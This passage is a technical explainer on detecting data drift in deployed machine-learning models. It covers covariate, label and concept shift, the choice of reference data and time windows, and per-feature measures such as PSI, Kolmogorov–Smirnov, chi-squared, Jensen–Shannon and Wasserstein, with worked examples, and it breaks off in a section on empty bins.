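# Detecting data drift in deployed models: measuring batches, flagging single inputs and deciding when to retrain

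## What drift detection measures and why it is needed

Data drift is a change over time in the distribution of the inputs that a deployed machine-learning model receives. The distribution is how often each kind of input occurs, which determines, for example, the share of loan applicants who are under 25 or the brightness of a typical X-ray. Drift detection uses statistical methods to notice such a change. Nearly all of these methods compare a reference sample of historical inputs, taken from the training data or from logs, with a live window of recent inputs, such as one day's requests or the last 1,000.

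Deployed models need drift detection because they rarely fail visibly. A trained model is a fixed function that returns an answer for any input in the right format, whether or not that input resembles the training data. Conventional software often crashes or logs an error when it receives unexpected input, but a pneumonia classifier given a blurred X-ray from a faulty scanner still returns a probability between 0 and 1. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, wrote that such systems "tend to fail silently". The usual dashboards do not help much, since they track response times and error rates. As Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse.

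A deployed model's inputs arrive with every request, but the correct answers, called labels, are often unavailable to check its predictions against. Discussing a system that identifies skin lesions, Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) remark in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* that nobody would need the model if labels were available at prediction time. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, puts the wait for labels at days or weeks for card fraud, where they come from customers reporting charges they did not make; months to years for insurance claims; and possibly years for clinical outcomes. Some labels never arrive, because acting on a prediction can remove the evidence of whether it was right. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment, for example, may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

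### Three kinds of shift

Write $X$ for an input and $Y$ for its correct answer. Their joint distribution, which gives the probability of each pair of input and answer, splits into two factors:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

The first factor, $P(X)$, is how often each input occurs. The second, $P(Y \mid X)$, is how likely each answer is given the input, which is what a classifier tries to learn. The same distribution also equals $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$, where $P(Y)$ is how common each answer is and $P(X \mid Y)$ is how the inputs with that answer are distributed. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

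In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. *DC-Check* (2022), a checklist for building reliable machine-learning systems, gives the example of a model that receives lower-quality images after deployment. The relationship between image and answer is unchanged, but the model may still do badly because it learned that relationship only for inputs like those in its training data. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, documentation from a company that makes monitoring software, includes a toy example in which a decision tree starts to misclassify inputs as they shift into a region absent from training.

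In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray.

Suppose that the model's only input is whether the patient coughs, and that 80% of pneumonia patients cough, compared with 10% of everyone else. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, the chance that a coughing patient has it is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0999), or about 0.8%. When 5% have it, the chance is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. A model that still uses August's odds will badly underestimate the risk. So label shift changes $P(Y \mid X)$ too, but only through the change in $P(Y)$. It also changes the distribution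 of inputs, since the share of patients who cough rises from 10.1% to 13.5%.

In concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes. *dashi* (2026), a paper on a software library for characterising shifts, gives the example of hospitals changing their definition of sepsis from the SIRS criteria, which are based on signs of inflammation, to the SOFA criteria, which are based on organ failure. The same patient's chart can count as sepsis under one definition but not the other.

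The names for these changes vary between papers. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, which most other authors call concept shift or concept drift. Some authors use "drift" on its own to mean only this case. Readers can compare papers by checking which factor each one holds fixed.

### Telling a change from chance

Two samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly, so a detector has to distinguish real change from chance variation. Suppose 10% of a clinic's past patients were over 80, and 14 of the 100 patients in today's window are over 80. If nothing has changed, a window of 100 will contain 14 or more such patients about 12% of the time. This 12% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the distribution is the same as before.

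An engineer sets the significance level in advance, commonly at 0.05, and a p-value below it raises an alert. The p-value for today's patients is 0.12, so it does not raise one. The significance level is also the rate of false alarms, which are alerts raised when the distribution has not changed. A single daily test at 0.05 will therefore produce about 18 false alarms in a year without drift.

Statistical power is the probability that the test raises an alert when the distribution has changed. It depends heavily on window size. If the true share of over-80s has risen to 14%, a window of 100 patients will trigger an alert only about a third of the time, while a window of 1,000 will trigger one about 98% of the time. When a small window triggers no alert, this is therefore only weak evidence that the distribution hasn't changed.

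A drift test can produce a tiny p-value even when the change is small and harmless. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a 2022 study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered to operations.

Age is easy to compare because it is a single number. Images and text are harder. A greyscale picture of 200 by 200 pixels is a list of 40,000 numbers, and small differences between pixels are a poor guide to what the picture shows. Engineers therefore often compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a shorter list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, so that inputs the network treats as similar get similar lists. BERT, a widely used language model, turns a piece of text into 768 numbers. The comparison then depends on which information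 the network learned to keep.

### What inputs alone cannot show

Suppose half of a lender's applicants are type A and half are type B. Last year, 2% of type A and 10% of type B defaulted. This year, the rates have swapped. The lender's model now ranks applicants backwards, but the applications are still half A and half B, so inspecting them cannot reveal the problem.

A monitor that reads only inputs computes some number from a sample of $X$. If the change leaves $P(X)$ the same, the distribution of that number also stays the same, so the monitor's probability of detecting the change equals its false-alarm rate. Adding the model's predictions or its confidence does not help, because an unchanged model computes both from the same inputs.

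Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated the problem using a survey on mental health among technology workers. They fitted a simulator to the survey and used it to test a classifier that predicts whether a respondent seeks treatment. They then reduced the link between treatment and one answer, on whether the condition interferes with work, to half its original strength over 20 steps, while keeping the distribution of inputs fixed. Precision, the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.69, with a low of 0.64 on the way. Tests on the three most influential inputs showed no significant change at any step. One monitor, which tracked the largest change across all 22 inputs, crossed its alert line at 14 of the 21 measurements. These included two early ones at which precision was still about 0.78 and 0.80,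 so the alerts were not a useful sign of falling precision.

Timely labels would have shown whether precision had fallen. In the same simulation, at 300 cases a day, a detector set to fire when precision fell by more than five points first fired at step 6 with instant labels and at step 10 with labels delayed by a week. With a month's delay, it had not fired by the end of the simulation, which covered roughly five weeks of traffic.

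Solozobov ran a similar test on 590,540 online transactions, relabelling more and more of the frauds as legitimate while leaving every input untouched. The recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2% in the last 30-day window, but the monitoring signals were identical to those from the run with no change, as the set-up guaranteed. Both experiments show how the blind spot looks to an operator, but they cannot show how often it occurs.

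Researchers disagree about whether changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ can usually be noticed from inputs alone. Cobb and Van Looveren accept that a change confined to $P(Y \mid X)$ is impossible to identify this way, but they argue that it is a strong assumption that $P(X)$ stays perfectly still while the rest of the world changes. On this view, most real changes leave some trace in the inputs. Solozobov's counterexample is fraud, where criminals have every reason to make their payments look like everyone else's. Relying on such traces therefore seems reasonable unless someone is trying to hide, when it becomes risky. Even when there is a trace, it only hints that the model's performance may have dropped. Estimating the size of the drop without labels is infeasible without further assumptions, according to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025),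 a thesis on this problem.

### A batch or a single input

Drift detection has two separate tasks. The first is to determine whether a batch of live inputs differs from past inputs, using an aggregate measure that gives one number for the whole live window. The second is to determine whether a particular input falls outside the past data, using a per-input score. An input counts as anomalous if its score passes a stated cut-off.

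Detecting drift in a batch and detecting a single anomalous input are separate tasks. If 40% of today's patients are over 80 instead of the usual 10%, the batch has changed, but no individual patient is unusual because the earlier data include thousands of patients over 80. If one scan among 10,000 is upside down, that scan is anomalous, but the batch measure barely changes. Rabanser and colleagues state that their batch method cannot determine whether a given sample belongs to the old distribution, and that with only one example the task becomes anomaly detection. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) makes the same distinction.

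The answers also lead to different actions. A changed batch calls for an investigation, which may lead to retraining the model, and retraining takes labels, computing and staff time. The investigation should come first because a fault in the data pipeline can look just like drift. If a sensor starts to report wrong values, the recorded inputs change but the relation that the model should learn does not, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) classes adapting to such data as an error. When a single input is anomalous, the system can abstain (withhold its answer) or pass the case to a human reviewer. It must do so before anyone acts on the prediction, whereas a batch measure has to wait until enough inputs have accumulated. One upside-down scan is not a good reason to retrain a model, and a clinic that withheld every prediction because its patients had grown older would lose many good predictions.

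### Origins and evidence

The methods come from several fields that developed separately. The population stability index, a one-number comparison of two histograms, is traditionally used in credit scoring, and Solozobov describes it as still the most common monitoring metric in financial services. Engineers and statisticians developed change detection, which looks for the moment when a stream of measurements switches from one distribution to another; a standard textbook by Basseville and Nikiforov dates from 1993. Research on dataset shift also builds on older work. Lipton and colleagues trace their own problem to 1977 econometric work on nonrandom samples, and found after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of their estimator in 1966. For covariate shift, they cite Shimodaira, who in 2000 proposed weighting each training example by how much more common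 its input has become.

Despite that long history, there is little solid evidence on how well monitoring works in practice. In a November 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues gathered 94 sources on monitoring machine-learning systems in production. Of these, 37 were academic, and the rest were preprints, company material and, above all, the websites of monitoring tools. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated their monitoring in live production. Only two of the 94 monitored concept drift.

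The review left out methods that had been run only on benchmarks, so its sources are the closest to practice and should be the most likely to report live results. It also covers all kinds of monitoring, from response times to chatbot safety, so even the nine are not all tests of drift detection. Much of what researchers know about the detectors' performance comes from experiments in which they created the shift themselves. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, added noise to images or deleted examples of one class.

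## Choosing the reference data, the time window and the representation

A drift test compares two samples, and its result depends heavily on which historical inputs form the reference sample, how many recent inputs go into the live window, and how both are represented. Poor choices can cause a false alarm every Monday or make the test miss a year of slow change. Some faults are easier to find without statistics, so the checks for those should run first.

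### Schema and missing-value checks

A schema defines what each field should contain, such as its type, permitted range or possible categories. A schema check can reject an age of −4 in a single record without a reference sample. Naveed and colleagues also list completeness (how many values are present) and freshness (how recent they are) among the properties to monitor while a system prepares data for its model.

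Simple checks can find problems that drift tests miss. Before testing any drift detectors, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, counted the distinct values in each column of a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds recommendations at the online retailer Trendyol. Of 158 numeric columns, 148 contained only zeros, including the counts of users and shopping carts. A drift test would never flag these columns, because their values are zero in both the reference data and the new data.

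Missing values are harder to turn into a useful alarm. Engineers at Meta used to receive an alert when the share of non-missing values for a feature (one input variable) dropped by more than 30%. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that so many alerts were false that engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. Meta's datasets can have tens of thousands of features, and a model often works just as well when an unimportant one breaks. Whatever the threshold, missing values should be counted before the pipeline replaces them with an average, because the replacements look like real values.

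Schema checks also let through values that are wrong but plausible. *Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems* (Baier and Dragiev, 2021) gives the example of a payment system that starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros. A €45 order arrives as 4,500, which is a valid positive number, and only a comparison with past orders shows the problem. Drift tests can miss faults too. If a source table stops updating, some features keep the same distribution, so a drift test finds nothing, but checking when the table was last updated would catch the fault at once.

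### Training-serving skew

Training-serving skew is a difference between the feature values a model learned from and the values it receives in use, caused by the way the system computes them. For example, a feature might count a customer's purchases over the past seven days. If two of five purchases have not yet reached the database when the live model makes a prediction, the model receives a count of three. The training job runs weeks later on a complete log and counts all five, so the two values differ even though the customer's behaviour is the same.

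*USDB* (2026), a paper on the storage behind ByteDance's recommender systems, reports that models often improve in offline tests and then do worse in live trials. It names mismatches between the user histories used in training and those used live as a main cause. Cutting the log off at the time of the prediction does not solve this, because a record that arrives late can belong in the middle of the history. Training also requires information about which records the live model had read.

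Separate code for training and live use is another cause. Training reads stored data in bulk while a live system has to respond quickly, so teams may end up with two versions of the same calculation. A common remedy is a feature store, a shared system that supplies features for both uses. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes feature stores and shared code as a guarantee that the transformations match. They do ensure that both uses apply the same formula, but the live values that go into it can still be out of date, as *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out.

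The best test for skew is to log the values that the live model received, recompute them for the same requests with the training code, and look for mismatches. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, describes a check of this kind. Comparing paired records is much more sensitive than comparing distributions. If the live system undercounts purchases by one for three customers in 1,000, the histogram barely changes, but the paired check finds all three.

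### Training data, held-out data or production logs

Skew affects the choice of reference sample because it is present from the first day. Testing against training data may raise an alarm as soon as the model goes live, while testing against logged production inputs will not, since both samples contain the same error.

Training data are the obvious reference because they show what the model learned from, but the model can partly memorise them. Suppose a classifier is at least 99% confident on 90% of its training images, but on only 70% of new images from the same source. A monitor that compares confidence will then report drift in nearly every large window, even though the source has not changed. Comparing raw features avoids this problem, because a patient's age is the same whether or not the model trained on that patient.

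The same thing can happen with any processing step fitted to the reference sample. *Background*, in the documentation of the drift-detection library Alibi Detect, therefore recommends using one part of the historical data for fitting and holding out the rest as the reference. Training data can work well as the reference when nothing has been fitted to it. DataEval's tutorial *Monitor shifts in operational data* compares 5,717 training photographs with 5,823 others, using a ready-made network that the tutorial does not train on either set. None of its four detectors reports drift until the tutorial adds noise to the second set, and then all four do.

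Held-out data avoid the memorisation problem, but they come from the same period and pipeline as the training data, so they too differ from live inputs if there is skew. Logged production inputs are a better baseline for detecting later changes because they have passed through the live pipeline. However, anything already wrong when logging began becomes part of that baseline. It therefore makes sense to compare the first live inputs with held-out data, resolve any differences, and only then use the logs as the baseline.

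Whatever its source, the reference sample needs to be drawn the same way as the live window. Pullu and colleagues took the first 10,000 rows of one table as their reference and compared them with the first 20,000 rows of successive blocks from an ordered stream. One standard test, run column by column, then flagged every block, whether or not it contained drift. Two columns of identification numbers differed so much between the samples that they masked the change the researchers had added. The researchers could not tell whether the sampling or the large number of distinct identifiers caused this, and suggest matching the sampling or dropping those columns.

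A reference can also be too varied for the window. A camera's reference images may cover a whole year of weather, while an hour of live images may show only rain. In *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances*, Viehmann (2021) reports p-values as low as $10^{-10}$ in cases where a person would see no relevant drift. He proposes matching the window to only part of the reference, such as the most similar quarter. This should still detect a frozen camera that keeps sending one ordinary picture, because the copies have to match a quarter of the reference images, not just the one they resemble.

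### Fixed and rolling references

A fixed reference stays the same until someone replaces it, while a rolling reference moves forward with the live window. Tests against a rolling reference can miss slow drift. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a month, and the share over 80 rises by half a percentage point each month, from 10% to 16% in a year. A test at the 0.05 level that compares each month with the previous one raises an alert only 6% or 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. A test against the original month has about a 98% chance of raising an alert by the end of the year.

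A rolling reference also gives only a limited time to notice a sudden change. Once the new inputs have filled the reference, the two samples match again and the alarm stops, even if nobody has dealt with the cause.

A fixed reference, by contrast, keeps triggering alarms for changes the team has already accepted. If the clinic takes on a nursing home's residents and the share of patients over 80 jumps to 20%, the team may check the model, find that it still works and accept the change. The alarm will still sound every month, and a new, harmful change would be hard to notice. Replacing the reference after accepting a change solves this. The original is still worth keeping, because a long series of small accepted changes adds up to the same slow drift that a rolling reference hides.

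Recent history can also mix different conditions. In one experiment in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, earlier patterns kept returning, and a reference window of 1,000 recent cases covered more than one of them. The resulting estimate of the model's normal accuracy was off by 0.313, compared with 0.003 in a stream with an abrupt change. The experiment measured accuracy, but a reference sample of inputs can mix conditions in the same way.

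### Window length

A longer live window gives a test more power but takes longer to fill. A clinic that sees 100 patients a day needs ten days to collect 1,000, which is enough to reliably detect a rise from 10% to 14% in the share of patients aged over 80.

Baier and Dragiev simulated this trade-off with a feature that averaged 100, comparing windows of 10, 100 and 1,000 inputs with 10,000 training values. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values in one sample would have to move, on average, to match the other. With 10 inputs the distance was often high although nothing had changed, while with 1,000 it stayed low. When they then lowered the average to 90, the distance rose slowly for the longest window, because it is about $10k/n$ when $k$ of the $n$ inputs in a window come from after the change. If the alert level is 5, a window of 100 reaches it after about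 50 new inputs and a window of 1,000 after about 500.

Baier and Dragiev recommend the smallest window for which the distance stays low when nothing has changed. The right size depends on the measure. For the population stability index, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found frequent false alarms below about 200 inputs. The right size also depends on the kind of drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that short windows suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones. A team concerned about both can run a short window and a long one together, though this produces more false alarms.

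### Weekly and seasonal cycles

Many inputs follow a cycle, which a test can easily flag as drift. Suppose a payment company handles 1,000 payments a day. Business cards make up 30% of payments on weekdays and 9% at weekends, an average of 24% over the week. This Monday the share is 30.6%, which is well above the weekly average but close to the usual weekday share.

When the reference is the past four whole weeks, the difference is 6.6 percentage points and the p-value is about 0.000002, so the test raises an alarm, as it would on nearly every normal weekday. When the reference is the past four Mondays, which average 30%, the difference is 0.6 points and the p-value is about 0.7, so there is no alarm.

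The whole-week reference can also hide a real change. If a fault cuts Monday's share of business cards from 30% to 24%, the share matches the weekly average and the test shows no drift. Testing against earlier Mondays instead gives a p-value of about 0.0002. However, a Monday-only reference has 4,000 payments instead of 28,000 and takes a month to collect.

Shankar and colleagues recommend comparing a Monday with each recent day separately, so that the system learns how much days normally differ. One simple rule they describe accepts any value within a set number of standard deviations of the last seven days' average. In the payment example, the daily shares have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, so a limit of three standard deviations would accept anything from zero to about 50%. That range prevents the false alarm on a normal Monday but also misses the fault, so the rule works best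 for features without a strong weekly pattern.

The same approach works for cycles within a day. Baier and Dragiev compare payments at 2 p.m. only with training data from that time of day. Handling yearly cycles takes at least a year of history, and a rolling reference can make their effect worse because it compares each season with the one before. In *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) measured this effect in a related problem, spotting customers who are buying less. The usual method compares the next few months with the last few. On three public datasets, 37% to 69% of the declines it found disappeared in a comparison of the same months a year apart. However, the year-on-year comparison needs more history and gives no alarm when a stable period follows a decline.

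With less than a year of data, a team can either accept some seasonal alarms or loosen the alert threshold at certain times of year. *dashi* suggests season-aware thresholds for health data, where a reference sample collected mostly in one season can under-represent the others.

### Raw features, components, embeddings and outputs

The last choice is the representation, the form in which the test compares inputs. A representation can cause the test to miss a change in the input distribution by discarding the part of the input that changed. It may still be worth using, because it can also discard noise that would hide a change.

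Raw features are the easiest to act on, since an alarm points to a named column. Their main weakness is that testing each column separately misses changes in how the columns relate. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are children, who receive low doses of a drug, and half are adults, who receive high ones. If a fault swaps the doses, half of the patients are still children and half of the doses are still low, so separate tests detect no change. Testing columns jointly can reveal the swap, but Baier and Dragiev doubt that it is useful to learn that, say, 20 features have shifted collectively.

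Principal component analysis replaces the original features with weighted sums of them, called components, chosen to capture as much of the variation in the historical data as possible. Engineers usually keep the first few components and drop the rest, so they miss any change confined to the dropped ones. For example, suppose a machine's temperature ranges from 20 to 80 degrees and two thermometers measure it. They normally agree, so the first component is in effect their average and the second is their difference, which is always close to zero. If one thermometer starts reading three degrees too high, the average rises by only 1.5 degrees, which is hard to notice within the normal range. The difference rises from about zero to three, but an engineer who kept only the first component won't see it. Components are also hard to interpret, and Shankar and colleagues rejected them for monitoring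 at Meta partly because an unusual component does not show which feature is broken.

Embeddings, which engineers also use for prompts to language models, can hide changes that training has made the network insensitive to. A network that recognises objects in any light may give bright and dim photographs similar embeddings, so a drift test on them could miss a failing lamp. Alibi Detect makes a similar point about text: because training shapes the embeddings, a test on them does not strictly measure drift in the inputs. Replacing the network also changes the embeddings, so the reference sample must be re-embedded with the new network before any further comparison.

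Monitoring a model's outputs takes little extra computation, because the system already produces them, and Rabanser and colleagues found that they can work well for detecting shifts. Outputs don't reflect changes that leave the predictions unaffected, which helps if the aim is to avoid alarms about harmless changes. But they can also hide changes that matter. If a lender's model starts to give older applicants higher risk scores and younger ones lower scores, the overall distribution of scores can stay the same. Some monitors track the model's uncertainty instead, assuming that the model will be less certain about unfamiliar inputs, but this fails when the model is confidently wrong.

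## Measuring change in one feature at a time

The simplest drift test compares a single feature's values in the live window with its values in the reference sample. Five common measures are the population stability index (PSI), the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the chi-squared test, Jensen–Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance. They can give different results on the same data because some use only the number of inputs in each bin, while others use the order of the values or the distance between them.

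A delivery company's model might predict arrival times partly from trip length. In the reference sample, trips are spread evenly between 0 and 40 km, so each of four 10 km bins holds 25% of them. In the live window, the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so trips have become shorter.

### The population stability index

PSI compares the share of inputs in each bin. If $q_i$ is the reference share of bin $i$ and $p_i$ is its live share, then

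$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a bin can add to the total but never reduce it. For the delivery company, the sum works out as follows.

| Trip length | Reference | Live | Difference | ln(live/reference) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 km | 25% | 40% | +0.15 | +0.470 | 0.071 |
| 10–20 km | 25% | 30% | +0.05 | +0.182 | 0.009 |
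| 20–30 km | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 30–40 km | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Total | | | | | 0.228 |

The shares of the shortest and longest trips both changed by 15 percentage points, but the longest trips contribute nearly twice as much. Their share fell from 25% to 10%, a factor of 2.5, while the share of the shortest trips rose from 25% to 40%, a factor of 1.6.

PSI works for categories, such as payment type, and for numbers grouped into bins. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* points out that PSI ignores the order of the bins. If the live shares were 40%, 10%, 20% and 30%, PSI would still be 0.228, although the average trip would be 1 km shorter instead of 5 km shorter.

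PSI also depends on the choice of bins. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives an example in which ten bins that each held 10% of borrowers come to hold 5% and 15% alternately. The PSI is 0.275, but merging each pair of neighbouring bins reduces it to zero.

PSI is measured in nats, the unit of information that comes from using natural logarithms, and few people have a feel for them. If a feature has a bell-shaped distribution that shifts without changing its spread, PSI with fine bins is roughly the square of the shift in standard deviations. A PSI of 0.1 then corresponds to a shift of about a third of a standard deviation, and 0.25 to half of one.

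Those two values are the customary limits. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. A PSI below 0.1 calls for no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean that the model needs rebuilding. Other sources set the upper limit at 0.2, including *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI. The delivery company's PSI of 0.228 is therefore a moderate change if the upper limit is 0.25 and a significant one if it is 0.2.

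### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and chi-squared tests

The KS statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of inputs at or below each value:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{live}}(x) \right|$$

At the upper edges of the four bins, the cumulative shares are 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% in the reference and 40%, 70%, 90% and 100% in the live window. The largest gap is 0.20, at 20 km, because 70% of live trips are shorter than that, compared with 50% of reference trips. Since the statistic is a difference between two shares, it always lies between 0 and 1 and is easy to explain.

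Whether a gap of 0.20 is significant depends on the sample sizes, $n$ and $m$. The 5% critical value is about $1.36\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$, which is 0.27 for two samples of 50 trips and 0.19 for two samples of 100. The gap therefore triggers an alert only with the larger samples.

These critical values are for unbinned measurements. Binning can hide the largest gap inside a bin, so the gap for the raw trip lengths might be more than 0.20. Potgieter and colleagues add that the correct critical values for binned data depend on the reference shares, which makes them harder to work out. Engineers who have the raw values should use them.

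The KS test also needs values with a natural order. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of how customers apply for credit: at a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. These channels have no natural order, so a cumulative share has no meaning.

The chi-squared test handles such categories. It compares the count in each bin with the count to expect if both samples came from the same distribution. Suppose the delivery company has 100 trips in each sample. The 30–40 km bin then holds 25 reference trips and 10 live ones, so the expected count is 17.5 in each. Every count adds

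$$\frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

and the eight counts together give 10.9. The critical value depends on the degrees of freedom, which is the number of bins minus one, because the last share follows from the others. For four bins there are three degrees of freedom, and Purdue University's *Critical Values for Chi-Square Distribution* puts the 5% value at 7.815. The test therefore detects a change.

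### Jensen–Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(P \parallel M) = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/m_i)$, which measures how far $P$ is from $M$. With $M$ as the average of the live distribution $P$ and the reference distribution $Q$,

$$D_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \parallel M)$$

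The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, when they do not overlap at all. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) describes this fixed scale as an advantage because it makes values easier to interpret. PSI, by contrast, has no upper limit and can become extremely large when two distributions barely overlap. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that the fixed scale also makes the measure less sensitive to shifts.

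For the delivery company, the divergence is 0.028. For small changes, the divergence is about one-eighth of PSI, so the PSI limits of 0.1 and 0.25 do not apply to it. Engineers should also check whether their software returns the divergence or its square root. SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root, which is 0.167 here.

Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values would have to move for the samples to match. For a single feature, it equals the area between the two cumulative curves. If trips are spread evenly within each bin, the distance is 5 km.

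Wasserstein distance is easy to interpret because it has the same unit as the feature. A dispatcher can judge whether 5 km matters but would struggle to judge 0.028 nats. However, a distance in kilometres cannot be compared with one in years, so teams with many features often divide each distance by the feature's standard deviation. A few extreme values can also dominate the Wasserstein distance. One faulty record of 100,000 km in a window of 1,000 trips adds about 100 km to the distance but changes the KS statistic by at most 0.001.

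| Measure | Suitable data | Unit and range | Delivery example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | Categories or binned numbers | Nats, from 0 with no upper limit | 0.228 |
| KS statistic | Unbinned numbers | Difference in cumulative share, 0 to 1 | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared | Categories or binned numbers | No unit; grows with sample size | 10.9 with 100 trips in each sample |
| Jensen–Shannon | Categories or binned numbers | Nats, 0 to 0.693 | 0.028 |
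| Wasserstein | Numbers | The feature's own unit, from 0 with no upper limit | 5 km |

### Why the PSI limits need a sample size

The customary PSI limits are the same for 50 inputs and for a million, but PSI depends heavily on sample size when nothing has changed. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, use the following approximation for $B$ bins, $n$ live inputs and $m$ reference inputs without drift:

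$$\text{PSI} \approx \left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)\chi^2_{B-1}$$

Here $\chi^2_{B-1}$ is a random quantity that follows the chi-squared distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, so its average is $B-1$. With ten bins, 50 live inputs and a very large reference sample, the average PSI without drift is 9/50, or 0.18, which is high enough to warrant investigation under the customary limits.

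The 5% critical value for nine degrees of freedom is 16.92. Dividing it by the number of live inputs gives the PSI that only 5% of windows should exceed when there is no drift.

| Live inputs | 5% cut-off for PSI (ten bins, very large reference) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |

If the reference sample is only as large as the live window, these cut-offs double. For the delivery company's four bins, the cut-off is 0.31 with two samples of 50 and 0.16 with two samples of 100. The company's PSI of 0.228 is significant only with samples of 100, which agrees with the KS test.

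Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million windows for each of several sizes to see how often PSI reached 0.25. With ten bins, 50 inputs and no shift, it did so in 23.6% of windows. The approximation above predicts about 19%, so it is rough in small samples. Simulation is more reliable there and takes little effort. An engineer draws many windows of the right size from the reference shares, computes PSI for each, and sets the cut-off at the value that 5% of them exceed.

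Real portfolios can be this small. One example that Potgieter and colleagues took from a South African financial company had 50 borrowers in five risk categories, with ten expected in each. The actual counts were 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. PSI was 0.310, high enough to suggest rebuilding the model, but the chi-squared statistic was 9.4, just below its 5% critical value of 9.49.

In large samples the problem reverses, and the limits miss changes that a calibrated test would catch. Du Pisanie and Visagie ran a million simulations without drift at each of four sample sizes, from 1,000 to a million, and PSI never reached 0.1, so the limits cause practically no false alarms at these sizes. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026) tested a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, which corresponds to a PSI of only about 0.06. With calibrated cut-offs, PSI detected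 the shift 32% of the time with two samples of 200 and 96% with two samples of 1,000.

In the same experiment, Jensen–Shannon divergence detected fewer shifts than PSI in small and medium samples and almost the same number in large ones. This does not show that PSI is the better measure, because some of its extra detections may come with extra false alarms. Potgieter and colleagues found that PSI tends to exceed its approximate cut-offs too often in small samples. Jensen–Shannon divergence may exceed its own cut-offs too rarely in samples of that size.

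A comparison of PSI with the chi-squared test at eBay has a similar weakness. The company divides users at random into 100 equal groups for its experiments, and Nie and colleagues used PSI to check that the groups were equal. On 306 experiments with no fault, the chi-squared test raised 31 false alarms and PSI raised none. But they knew the expected shares exactly, which is equivalent to having an infinitely large reference, and still used the cut-off for two samples of equal size, which is twice as high as the one for known shares. When two distributions are close, PSI multiplied by $n$ almost equals the chi-squared statistic, so the higher cut-off probably explains most of the difference.

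### Empty bins

PSI fails when a bin is empty in one sample, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues used a simulated credit dataset with a bin for very large debts. The bin contained no customers in the reference sample and a few in the new one, so PSI was infinite even though both samples came from the same distribution.

When bins are narrow, PSI often has no finite value. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* describes 1,800 simulated comparisons of 1,000 reference values with 50 to 1,000 new ones, many of them shifted. When the software chose the bins automatically, PSI was finite in only four comparisons.

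The several fixes give very different results. Suppose a bin holds 10% of 1,000 reference inputs but none of 50 live ones.

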